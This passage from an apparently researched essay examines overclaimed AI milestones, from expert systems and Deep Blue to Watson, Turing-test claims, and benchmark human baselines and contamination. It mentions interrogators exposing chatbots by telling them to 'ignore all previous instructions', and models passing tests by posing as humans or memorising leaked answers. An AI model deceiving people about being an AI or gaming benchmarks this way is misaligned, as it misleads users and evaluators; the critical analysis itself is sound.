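The panelists disagreed about whether inflated expectations would do any harm. Roger Schank, also of Yale, dismissed the press as irrelevant but worried about the many large companies setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training. When those groups failed, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, who would then lose interest too. Schank admitted to some overclaiming himself. When a colleague told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, he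 had replied that he could do it in ten years, and he told the audience that he hadn't.

John McDermott did not clearly see how disappointment would lead to funding cuts. He thought a manager who expected a perfect system and got a useful one would simply become better informed. When someone in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1, he named several but could not say how much they saved or how regularly anyone used them. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shakeout among companies but steady or rising government funding.

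Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about his own agency, DARPA, which gave up its flagship autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. A new head of its computing office, who regarded expert systems as merely "clever programming", cut AI funding heavily. The market for specialized AI workstations also collapsed in 1987. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the worst case was happening "just as described". This is a little too strong, since Japan funded the Fifth Generation until 1992, DARPA's speech recognition work went well, and South Korea's AI funding was rising. But the American and British decline was real, and it lasted much longer than the cuts of the 1970s.

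Overclaiming was one of several causes of the collapse of expert systems. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in them at about $1 billion in 1985 alone and concludes that researchers should be careful about their claims. He also gives more practical reasons for the collapse. Expert systems failed on cases just outside their rules, could not learn, and cost too much to maintain. Diagnosis programs did little for doctors because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. The special workstations lost to cheaper general-purpose computers, and probably would have even if every expert system had worked. More modest advertising would have reduced the disappointment without making the products worth buying.

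The boom seems to have had little effect on forecasts of human-level AI. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about narrow commercial products, and the three published forecasts he found from 1971 to 1992 had no obvious connection with expert systems. Some press coverage was more ambitious. A 1982 Fortune article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but went on to describe how hard it was to make even simple programs work. In 1984 the same writer reported that Minsky and Schank thought expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. A reader who judged AI by the expert systems business would have been too optimistic, but the specialists gave no reason to expect general intelligence soon.

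### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. Herbert Simon's ten-year prediction missed by thirty years.

Deep Blue chose moves by searching ahead, with nothing like a person's sense of which part of the board matters. Like most chess programs, it examined its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line with an evaluation function, a formula that combines features such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king. It then worked backward, assuming each side would choose its best move, to find the move with the best guaranteed score.

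The difficulty is the number of positions. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead (three for each player) produces:

35⁶ ≈ 1.8 billion positions

A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that one of the players would never allow, because that player already has a better option elsewhere. When the program happens to examine the best moves first, the number falls to about twice the square root:

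2 × 35³ ≈ 86,000 positions

A program with ideal move ordering can therefore look almost twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. Deep Blue combined this method with 480 custom chess chips. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported in 2002 that it examined an average of 126 million positions per second during the match. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings.

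Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the rematch he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last, so Deep Blue won 3½–2½. Six games are too few to show which player was stronger. If the two had been equal, Deep Blue would have had an even chance of winning at least two of the three games that were not drawn. Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the machine in the second game and asked for another match, but IBM declined and retired Deep Blue.

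Later programs settled whether machines played better chess than the best humans. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. The 1997 claim was therefore premature about who played better chess, though it was correct that a machine could beat the champion under match conditions.

Before the match, Newsweek put Kasparov on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand", but Deep Blue could only play chess, and its win was not evidence of broader intelligence. A few days after the win, Drew McDermott argued in the New York Times that the machine really did think about chess, much as an airplane really flies without flapping its wings. He still called it unintelligent, because it was so narrow that it couldn't recognize a chess piece.

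Chess was also an unusually easy milestone to forecast once researchers stopped treating it as a test of general intelligence. Programs played rated games, and their ratings had risen fairly steadily for decades. Simon had no such record in 1957, but in 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the trend to predict that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000.

Nobody knows how much Deep Blue changed expert timelines. Muehlhauser knew of no survey of experts on human-level AI between 1972 and 2005, so there are no known surveys from just before and just after the match to compare.

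### Watson on television and in hospitals

IBM's next public contest was on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants answer indirect and often punning clues. In February 2011 its Watson system won a two-game match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful players.

For each clue, Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers and used more than a hundred techniques to score the evidence for each one. It combined these scores into a confidence level and buzzed only when that level was high enough. The confidence levels worked quite well even when Watson was wrong. It once answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, but its confidence was low and it had bet only $947.

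Watson won under unusual conditions. It received each clue as electronic text and was extremely quick on the buzzer, which matters a great deal when all three players know the answer. But IBM did not hide these conditions, and no earlier system could have answered enough of the clues to compete. The win was real, so any overclaim would have to come from what IBM said it implied.

IBM said that Watson's *Jeopardy!* win had large implications for medicine. A doctor, like a contestant, has a question and too much text to read, but the two tasks differ in other ways. IBM's researchers found that about 95% of *Jeopardy!* answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, so the correct answer was nearly always a short name that somebody had already written down. A cancer patient's records are incomplete and full of abbreviations, and doctors often disagree about the best treatment, so there may be no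 agreed answer to check a recommendation against.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began working with IBM in 2012 on a Watson system to advise doctors, starting with leukemia. By the time the project stopped, the center had spent about $62 million on it, and doctors had never used the system to treat patients outside of testing. Auditors from the University of Texas System criticized how the center had awarded and paid for the contracts. People often cite the audit as proof that Watson gave bad medical advice, but the auditors stated that they had not assessed the system's scientific basis or how well it worked.

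Evidence about the advice came from a different product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Doctors at Manipal hospital in Bangalore found that its recommendations agreed with those of their own specialists for 93% of 638 breast cancer patients. Agreement does not show that patients did better, and a system that agrees with specialists adds little where specialists are available. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents in which doctors complained of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to the documents, IBM had trained the system largely on a small number of invented patients. STAT found no report that the system had harmed anyone.

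IBM had meanwhile spent about $4 billion buying companies with medical data and software. In January 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, reportedly for a little over $1 billion. Most of what it sold was this data and software, so the loss is only a rough measure of what the Watson claims cost.

Watson disappointed its customers while investors were investing heavily in deep learning, a method based on large neural networks, and no AI winter followed. John McDermott's 1984 argument fits this case better than it fitted the 1980s, since buyers lost faith in one product while funding for the field kept growing. Watson's failure was also a poor predictor of what AI could do in medicine. Within a few years, language models built very differently were answering medical examination questions at a level that Watson's critics had little reason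 to expect.

### Counting old forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University and Kaj Sotala analyzed 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which seemed to support the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, and that current predictions looked like earlier ones that had already failed. They found no support for the popular theory that people tend to predict AI will arrive just before their own expected deaths.

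In 2016 Katja Grace, who ran the forecasting project AI Impacts, noticed that the published data used to compare experts with non-experts did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person made their prediction, and they agreed that the finding rested on an error. By then the finding had become a common reason for ignoring what AI researchers said about timelines.

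Muehlhauser objects more broadly that most of the forecasts came from a few sources. In a later version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, he found that 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one person, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced AI, gathered the collection. One of the institute's founders belonged to the futurist circle, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. People with friends in mainstream machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

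With so few independent groups, the clustering around twenty years could simply be because forecasters read and influenced each other. It is also little evidence of accuracy, because a 2012 prediction that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years meant 2027 to 2037. The early forecasts had failed by 2012, but the dates in most of the recent ones had not yet passed.

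## Eugene Goostman and later claims to have passed the Turing test

Forecasters of human-level AI need a way to tell when it has arrived. For decades the best-known candidate was the Turing test, which a machine passes if people exchanging typed messages with it cannot reliably tell it from a human. Chess had turned out not to need general intelligence, but a conversation can cover any subject, so a narrow program seemed much less likely to pass.

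### What Turing proposed

*Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Alan Turing thought it absurd to settle this by how people normally use the words, since that would amount to an opinion poll, so he proposed a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then decides which is the person. The machine succeeds if the interrogator is wrong as often as in a similar game played with a man and a woman.

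Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. A machine would therefore fool people at least 30% of the time by about 2000. Someone who guesses at random is wrong 50% of the time, so Turing was describing a machine that people would still usually detect. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, he said in 1952 that passing the unrestricted test would take at least 100 years.

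Turing therefore predicted a modest result in a short game first, and real success much later. Many people have since confused the two predictions, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that several accounts treat the short-game prediction as the rule for scoring the game. Even the modest result came later than he predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that by the end of the century, programs in the Loebner Prize, the main annual contest, had come nowhere near it.

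### The event at the Royal Society

On June 7, 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading held a contest between five programs at the Royal Society in London. Each of the 30 judges completed five sessions, typing to a program and a person at the same time for five minutes in each. Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of the 30 judges that it was human.

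The next day, the organizers announced in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. They defined passing as fooling people more than 30% of the time. Kevin Warwick, a visiting professor at Reading, said the milestone would "go down in history as one of the most exciting". He had gone further before the event, saying in the University of Reading's notice *Computer or human* that a machine able to fool you into believing it is human "is considered to be a living, thinking being".

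Many news outlets repeated the announcement without checking it. Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* (2014) lists 15 such headlines, including those from the Washington Post and the Guardian. Three of the headlines called Eugene Goostman a supercomputer, but it was an ordinary chatbot. The mistake came from the university's press release. The university later corrected its own page, but the original wording remains in *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) on Phys.org.

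Another chatbot, Cleverbot, had already scored higher than Eugene Goostman. In a 2011 test with four-minute conversations, 59% of votes called it human, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014) pointed out. The real people in that test scored only 63%. If 30% were the pass mark, Cleverbot would have passed in 2011. It worked by reusing things that people had typed to it in earlier conversations.

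Making Eugene a Ukrainian boy was clever because judges could attribute clumsy or irrelevant answers to his youth or poor English. Vladimir Veselov, one of the program's creators, explained that Eugene could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. Ray Kurzweil (2014) published his own conversation with the program in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there, it answered "Not too many." It also kept asking where he lived after he had told it.

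### What 10 judges out of 30 can show

Suppose for the sake of argument that 30% really were the pass mark. The contest still could not show that Eugene Goostman had reached it, because 30 judges are too few. A common way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For small samples, statisticians often use Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n is the number of judges and z is 1.96:

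(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Eugene fooled 10 of 30 judges, which gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval of roughly 19% to 51%. A program that fools 30% of judges on average would fool at least 10 out of 30 about 41% of the time, and one that fools only 25% would do so about 20% of the time. If one fewer judge had believed Eugene was human, its score would have been exactly 30%, which the university would not have counted as a pass.

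There were also five programs in the contest. If each had a true rate of 25%, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would fool 10 or more judges is:

1 − 0.80⁵ ≈ 67%

The same judges met all five programs, so the results were not fully independent, but the calculation shows how easily a contest like this can produce a winner above the threshold. Eugene Goostman had already scored 28% in a similar contest in 2012, and the difference between 28% and 33% could easily be due to chance.

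The interval just includes 50%, so the sample was also too small to rule out, on its own, that the judges were guessing. There is no reason to think they were, though, since twenty of them identified the program correctly in a short conversation, and it looks easy to catch in the published transcripts.

### The defense and the replies

Warwick expected people to object that other programs had already passed, and answered that this event had more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, was independently verified, and let the judges talk about anything. John Barnden of the University of Birmingham was the outside adjudicator. These were real strengths. A Techdirt commenter who claimed to have been a judge agreed that the conversations were unrestricted, but complained that five minutes was too short for two conversations at once, that the program's replies had built-in delays, and that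 some judges were confused about the rules. An adjudicator can confirm that 10 judges voted for the program, but that doesn't show that 30% was the right threshold.

Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, made the simplest objection in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. The 30% figure was Turing's prediction for 2000, but his standard was that interrogators should be no better at telling a machine from a person than at telling a man from a woman. Shanahan added that a program called PARRY had fooled 48% of psychiatrists in 1972 by imitating a patient with schizophrenia. The patient persona also gave people a reason to excuse strange answers.

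Other critics, such as the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, wanted a much harder test. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* (2014), he accepted that chatbots could probably fool 30% of people for five minutes, but thought this meant nothing. He held that a machine passes only if it can do everything a person can do with words, without anyone being able to tell the difference over a lifetime. This standard may be closer to what Turing cared about, but nobody could use it to settle a forecast because the test would take a lifetime to finish.

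In NeuroBanter's *The importance of being Eugene*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the announcement "a major overstatement" and said the program's character was a way of gaming the system. He also criticized the organizers for being very reluctant to release the transcripts, but granted that the program was a modest improvement on earlier chatbots. Seth also thought true AI would need a body, a separate objection that would apply equally to a program that passed fairly.

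People around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his public bet that a computer would pass the test by 2029. He replied that this was premature, that posing as a child with limited English effectively restricted the conversation, and that the five-minute limit made it easy to fool inexperienced judges. In an earlier book he had predicted a period of false announcements, which informed observers "probably including myself" would debunk.

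No forecast or funding decision is known to have changed because of the announcement. Kurzweil kept his forecast of 2029. The large shift he described in expert opinion, from a consensus of hundreds of years at a conference around 1999 to 25 to 50 years at another in 2006, came before the announcement. Shanahan worried that the claim would devalue serious AI research, and Veselov hoped it would boost interest in chatbots, but there is no good evidence that either happened. Most of the experts who might have revised their timelines were explaining within days why the result was weak.

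### Controlled tests of language models

The first controlled evidence of a pass came from language models about a decade later. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had participants talk for five minutes to either a person or a program. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. They judged real people to be human more often than they did GPT-4.

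A participant who judges one conversation at a time can decide that everyone is human, which makes the score hard to interpret. Turing's version avoids this because the interrogator compares a person and a machine side by side and has to choose which one is human. Random guessing would then give the machine a score of 50%. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), by two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported the results of such a test in March 2025. The full account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in a leading scientific journal in May 2026.

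Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human competing against the machine. Interrogators saw both conversations on a split screen, typed for up to five minutes and then chose which one was with the human. Jones and Bergen published their hypotheses in advance and analyzed 1,023 games. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were attentive enough to catch a weak program.

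The researchers gave the two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and included some background on the game and recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

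| System | Prompt | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games. The Wilson interval is about 67% to 78%, far above both 30% and 50%. The evidence that LLaMa passed is weaker. It won 45% of its games with undergraduates, which was not significantly below 50%, but the interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so those students may have had some ability to detect it.

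ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, which is within Eugene Goostman's interval of 19% to 51%. The two tests had different rules and judges, so the comparison is rough, but the 2014 Royal Society result is compatible with a program no more convincing than ELIZA.

The persona prompt at first seems similar to Goostman's Ukrainian boy, and GPT-4.5 won twice as often with it as without it. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the result, because every program needs some kind of instructions and a model with none would admit to being an AI. They add that a machine in this test has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with, so a persona that excuses its mistakes is not enough. A bad answer that a judge might otherwise forgive still loses if the person in the other window gives a better one. This is a good reply, but the prompt is still part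 of the result. It is accurate to say that GPT-4.5 passed when told to play a particular character, but leaving out that condition would be an overclaim.

Jones and Bergen also describe five minutes as the length Turing suggested, although the figure comes from the same prediction as the 30%. To see whether the short limit had helped the machines, they ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 new online participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators still could not reliably pick out the language models. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%.

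The interrogators were ordinary people with no reward for being right, and most of them made small talk. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or told the other side to ignore all previous instructions, so people who know how to test a language model might do considerably better. But interrogators who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate.

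Later work has extended the method beyond conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 short tests on 37 AI systems with 1,916 human judges, using tasks that included captioning images, associating words and detecting objects. They describe the gap between people and AI as narrowing, which is a weaker claim than that people and AI are generally indistinguishable.

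### Why the better result drew less attention

The 2025 result was much stronger than the 2014 one but drew less attention, as Béchard noticed. When the journal version appeared, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) covered it in The Week's "Under the Radar" series. Nobody seems to have measured the difference in coverage or its causes, but several explanations are plausible.

In 2014, the claim that a computer could pass for human was startling because few people had ever had a good conversation with one. By 2025 it was no longer surprising. Many readers used chatbots regularly and could judge for themselves, and they had already seen the same claim made for Watson, Google's Duplex and LaMDA systems, and ChatGPT.

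The researchers also claimed less than Warwick, who had announced a historic moment in the study of thinking machines. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen said that the test was increasingly measuring "humanlikeness" and that the models won partly by making mistakes as a person would. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they cited style and conversational flow far more than knowledge, which supports his view. Not knowing something that any AI would know was one of the better signs that a witness was human. A model can therefore fail by knowing too much, which makes the test a poor measure of intelligence for systems that already know more than most people.

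This change in what people infer from the test is justified, much like the change after Deep Blue. But a forecaster who said before 2025 that passing would require general intelligence should still count the pass as evidence that either AI had advanced further than expected or the belief about the test was wrong. Warwick had called Eugene Goostman a "wake-up call to cybercrime", and the later experiments are far better evidence for that warning about fraud.

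### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

Kurzweil's bet shows what a stricter version of the test might look like. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor each staked a charitable donation, $20,000 in all, on whether a computer would pass by the end of 2029. Kapor bet against it because he thought a computer would lack any understanding of subtle human experiences and emotions. They spent months negotiating the rules, which Kurzweil published in advance in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002).

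Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

A committee chooses the judges and the human participants. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on it, and those two members select a third with a middle position. Candidates may invent a life history, but the persona would have to hold up for two hours with each judge instead of five minutes.

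The rules are weaker on statistics. If each judge independently had a 30% chance of believing the computer, at least two out of three would do so 22% of the time:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%

The ranking condition makes a lucky pass less likely. Every session must include at least three such trials, but the published rules do not specify how to combine the results. Jones and Bergen's experiments had the opposite weakness, with hundreds of interrogators but short conversations. Metaculus forecasters have given an 85% chance that a computer will meet the bet's conditions before 2030, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

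## Claims of human-level scores and the saturation of benchmarks, 2015 to 2026

Since about 2015, most claims that AI has matched people have come from benchmarks, because conversations with human judges are slow and expensive. Such a claim depends on a test set of questions, a metric for scoring the answers, and a human baseline, which is the score that some group of people achieved.

The test set, the metric and the human baseline can each inflate a claim of human-level performance. The test set may be easier than the real task, or its answer key may contain errors. The metric may penalize people for harmless differences in wording, and the baseline may come from a few hurried or badly paid workers. In 2015 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs, compared with 5.1% for humans. The human figure came from one person,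 who had labeled 1,500 images.

Later human baselines used more people but still had serious faults. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a popular set of language tasks. In a task with yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered only 100 of the roughly 3,200 questions that the systems answered. They got 89% right, and the best system listed got 92.4%. But the 95% Wilson interval for 89 out of 100 is about 81% to 94%, so the sample was too small to show that the system was better. In another task, the workers who set the baseline earned an average of $3.60 an hour.

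Some of the official answers were also wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer key lists "true" for the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. People who understood the passage would lose the point, while a system can sometimes gain it through the kind of statistical shortcut Mitchell described.

### Chinese-English translation

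*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, March 2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. The paper defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated how accurately each English sentence conveyed the Chinese one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best system averaged 69.0 and the human translations 68.5.

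This definition makes parity too easy to reach, because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference. The headline figures came from one sample of sentences, which the workers scored three times. In each of three other samples, the human translations scored higher than all of Microsoft's new systems, in one case by 66.6 to 65.2. None of these differences was significant on its own, and Hassan and colleagues did not pool the samples because they thought this might distort the standardized scores.

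Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft commissioned new human translations because the ones supplied with the test contained errors. Crowd workers scored the supplied translations at only 62.1, so Microsoft could have claimed that its system was better than people if it had used them as the baseline. The team also released its data and warned that the result might not apply to other languages or subjects.

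Microsoft's publicity was less careful. *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018) announced a system that could translate "with the same accuracy as a human from Chinese to English", without limiting the claim to news. A longer Microsoft post did quote Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, as saying the team had tried the "best-case situation" for data and resources.

Two groups then repeated the comparison using the released data. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between a human and a machine version. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 cases where they had a preference, which is consistent with chance. When judging whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178, a statistically significant majority.

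The Microsoft system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep its wording consistent. In an article about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car", the system used three different names for the app, including "Twitter Move Car". The crowd workers had rated sentences one at a time, in random order, so they could hardly have noticed the inconsistency.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) also found, in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, that half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. Evaluators ranked the human translations significantly higher on sentences first written in Chinese, while the machine was slightly but not significantly ahead on the others. Professional translators saw a gap between human and machine almost three times as wide as the one bilingual non-experts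 saw, but only two professionals took part, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

Microsoft had still made a large advance. On the scale that Toral and colleagues used, its system was 0.7 points behind the human translations and 4.3 points ahead of Google Translate. A forecaster who learned of the re-tests should have stopped believing in parity but still concluded that translation had improved nearly as much as the original claim suggested. Microsoft's claim was wrong in 2018, but it was probably premature by years rather than decades, since modern language models can translate a whole article at once, which removes the main handicap that Läubli and colleagues identified.

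### Reading comprehension

Two months earlier, Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) had reported results on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. A system from Alibaba scored 82.44 and one from Microsoft scored 82.65, while people scored 82.304. Alibaba Cloud quoted Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, welcoming "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

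SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a system only has to copy the right stretch of text from the paragraph to answer each one. The researchers calculated the human score by collecting at least three answers to each question from crowd workers, then treating one as the human attempt and the others as the correct answers. They encouraged workers to spend about 24 seconds on each question and paid them six cents for it. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) gives an example about the home of the Scottish Parliament. One worker chose "Edinburgh" and two chose "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score although nobody had misread anything.

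The headlines used exact match, a metric that gives no credit for a nearly identical answer. SQuAD's other official metric, F1, gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the given answer that belong to the correct one, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the given answer includes. If the correct answer is "Scottish Parliament building", the answer "Parliament building" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. Its F1 is 0.8, but its exact match score is zero. On the SQuAD leaderboard at the time, people had an F1 of 91.2 and Alibaba's system had 88.6, so the machines had passed people only on exact match.

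There was already good evidence that SQuAD scores overstated understanding. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added to each paragraph a sentence that looked relevant but did not answer the question. For example, when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system correctly answered "John Elway". With an added sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered "Jeff Dean".

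They tested sixteen systems, with these average F1 scores:

| | Original paragraph | One random distracting sentence | Most damaging of up to five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

The middle column gives the fairest comparison. Picking the worst of several attempts also counts ordinary human slips, which probably explains much of the drop in the human score to 79.5. Jia and Liang did not test the record-breaking systems of January 2018, which may have been less fragile. But their experiment shows that a system could score well on SQuAD largely by matching words.

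By 2023 the best specialized systems were 8.3 points ahead of people on exact match, but ChatGPT scored below both on several language benchmarks. Declerck and colleagues cite its score of 58% on a task that involved choosing the likelier of two causes or effects, where random guessing gives 50% and people scored 100%. They concluded that ChatGPT was still far from human level and left it out of their study. A forecaster who relied on these leaderboards would have ranked it behind much narrower systems, just as millions of people were seeing how broadly language models could read and write. Current models answer questions about documents far longer than a SQuAD paragraph, so the reading ability claimed in the 2018 headlines has largely arrived, through systems that ranked too low on the old leaderboards.

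### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed a score of 298 out of 400 for the model on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers, and placed it in the top 10% of test takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, in the bottom 10%.

The organization that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain how it had calculated GPT-4's. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) traced the probable source to a chart of results from Illinois in February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than July takers. The median was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups.

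| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People taking the exam in July | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The July figure comes from another Illinois chart. For the other two groups, Martínez estimated the average and spread from official data and assumed the scores followed a bell curve, so those percentiles are approximate. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. The researchers rejected his lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

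GPT-4 passed the bar exam comfortably and scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5, whichever comparison group is used for the percentiles. The raw scores were therefore better evidence of progress than the percentiles. They were weaker evidence about legal work, because the exam covers general law rather than the law of any particular state. People also take it without books, while a language model has been trained on a great deal of legal text.

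The bar exam was also one of GPT-4's better results. OpenAI reported that the model scored below the 5th percentile in competitive programming and solved only 3 of 45 hard problems on a popular coding site, but few people repeated those results. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 on professional exams and at programming, so the dispute over its bar exam percentile is now more useful for judging future claims than for judging what AI can do.

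### How saturation and contamination distort a trend

Forecasters often plot benchmark scores over time and extend the line. Saturation can make the line too flat, because a system near the maximum score has little room to show improvement. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can make it too steep.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, combine both effects in a formula for how well a question separates leading systems:

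d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best systems. The function φ is largest when θ and c are equal, because a question that all systems get right, or all get wrong, does not help to rank them. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much developers or their models have already seen or prepared for the question. Esposito and Zhang assume this relationship rather than estimating it from test results.

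The next table follows two imaginary systems. System A halves its error rate every year, but it loses every point on the 5% of questions for which the benchmark's answer key is wrong. System B's ability never improves. It correctly answers half of the questions that have not leaked, and it has memorized the answers to all those that have.

| Year | A's error rate on valid questions | A's score | Share of questions leaked to B | B's score |
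|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 76.0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 85.5% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 5% | 90.3% | 40% | 70% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 92.6% | 60% | 80% |

A forecaster looking only at the scores would conclude that A had nearly stopped improving and that B was advancing steadily.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, followed a curve something like A's. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and leading models were still at only about 90% in late 2024. The answer key was probably part of the reason, since Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the questions contained errors. MMLU could no longer show much of the progress that models were still making on GPQA, a harder set of graduate science questions. GPT-4 scored about 39% on GPQA in 2023. According to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling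 Human Scales* (2026), models later reached 85–88% on its most difficult part, where experts average about 70%.

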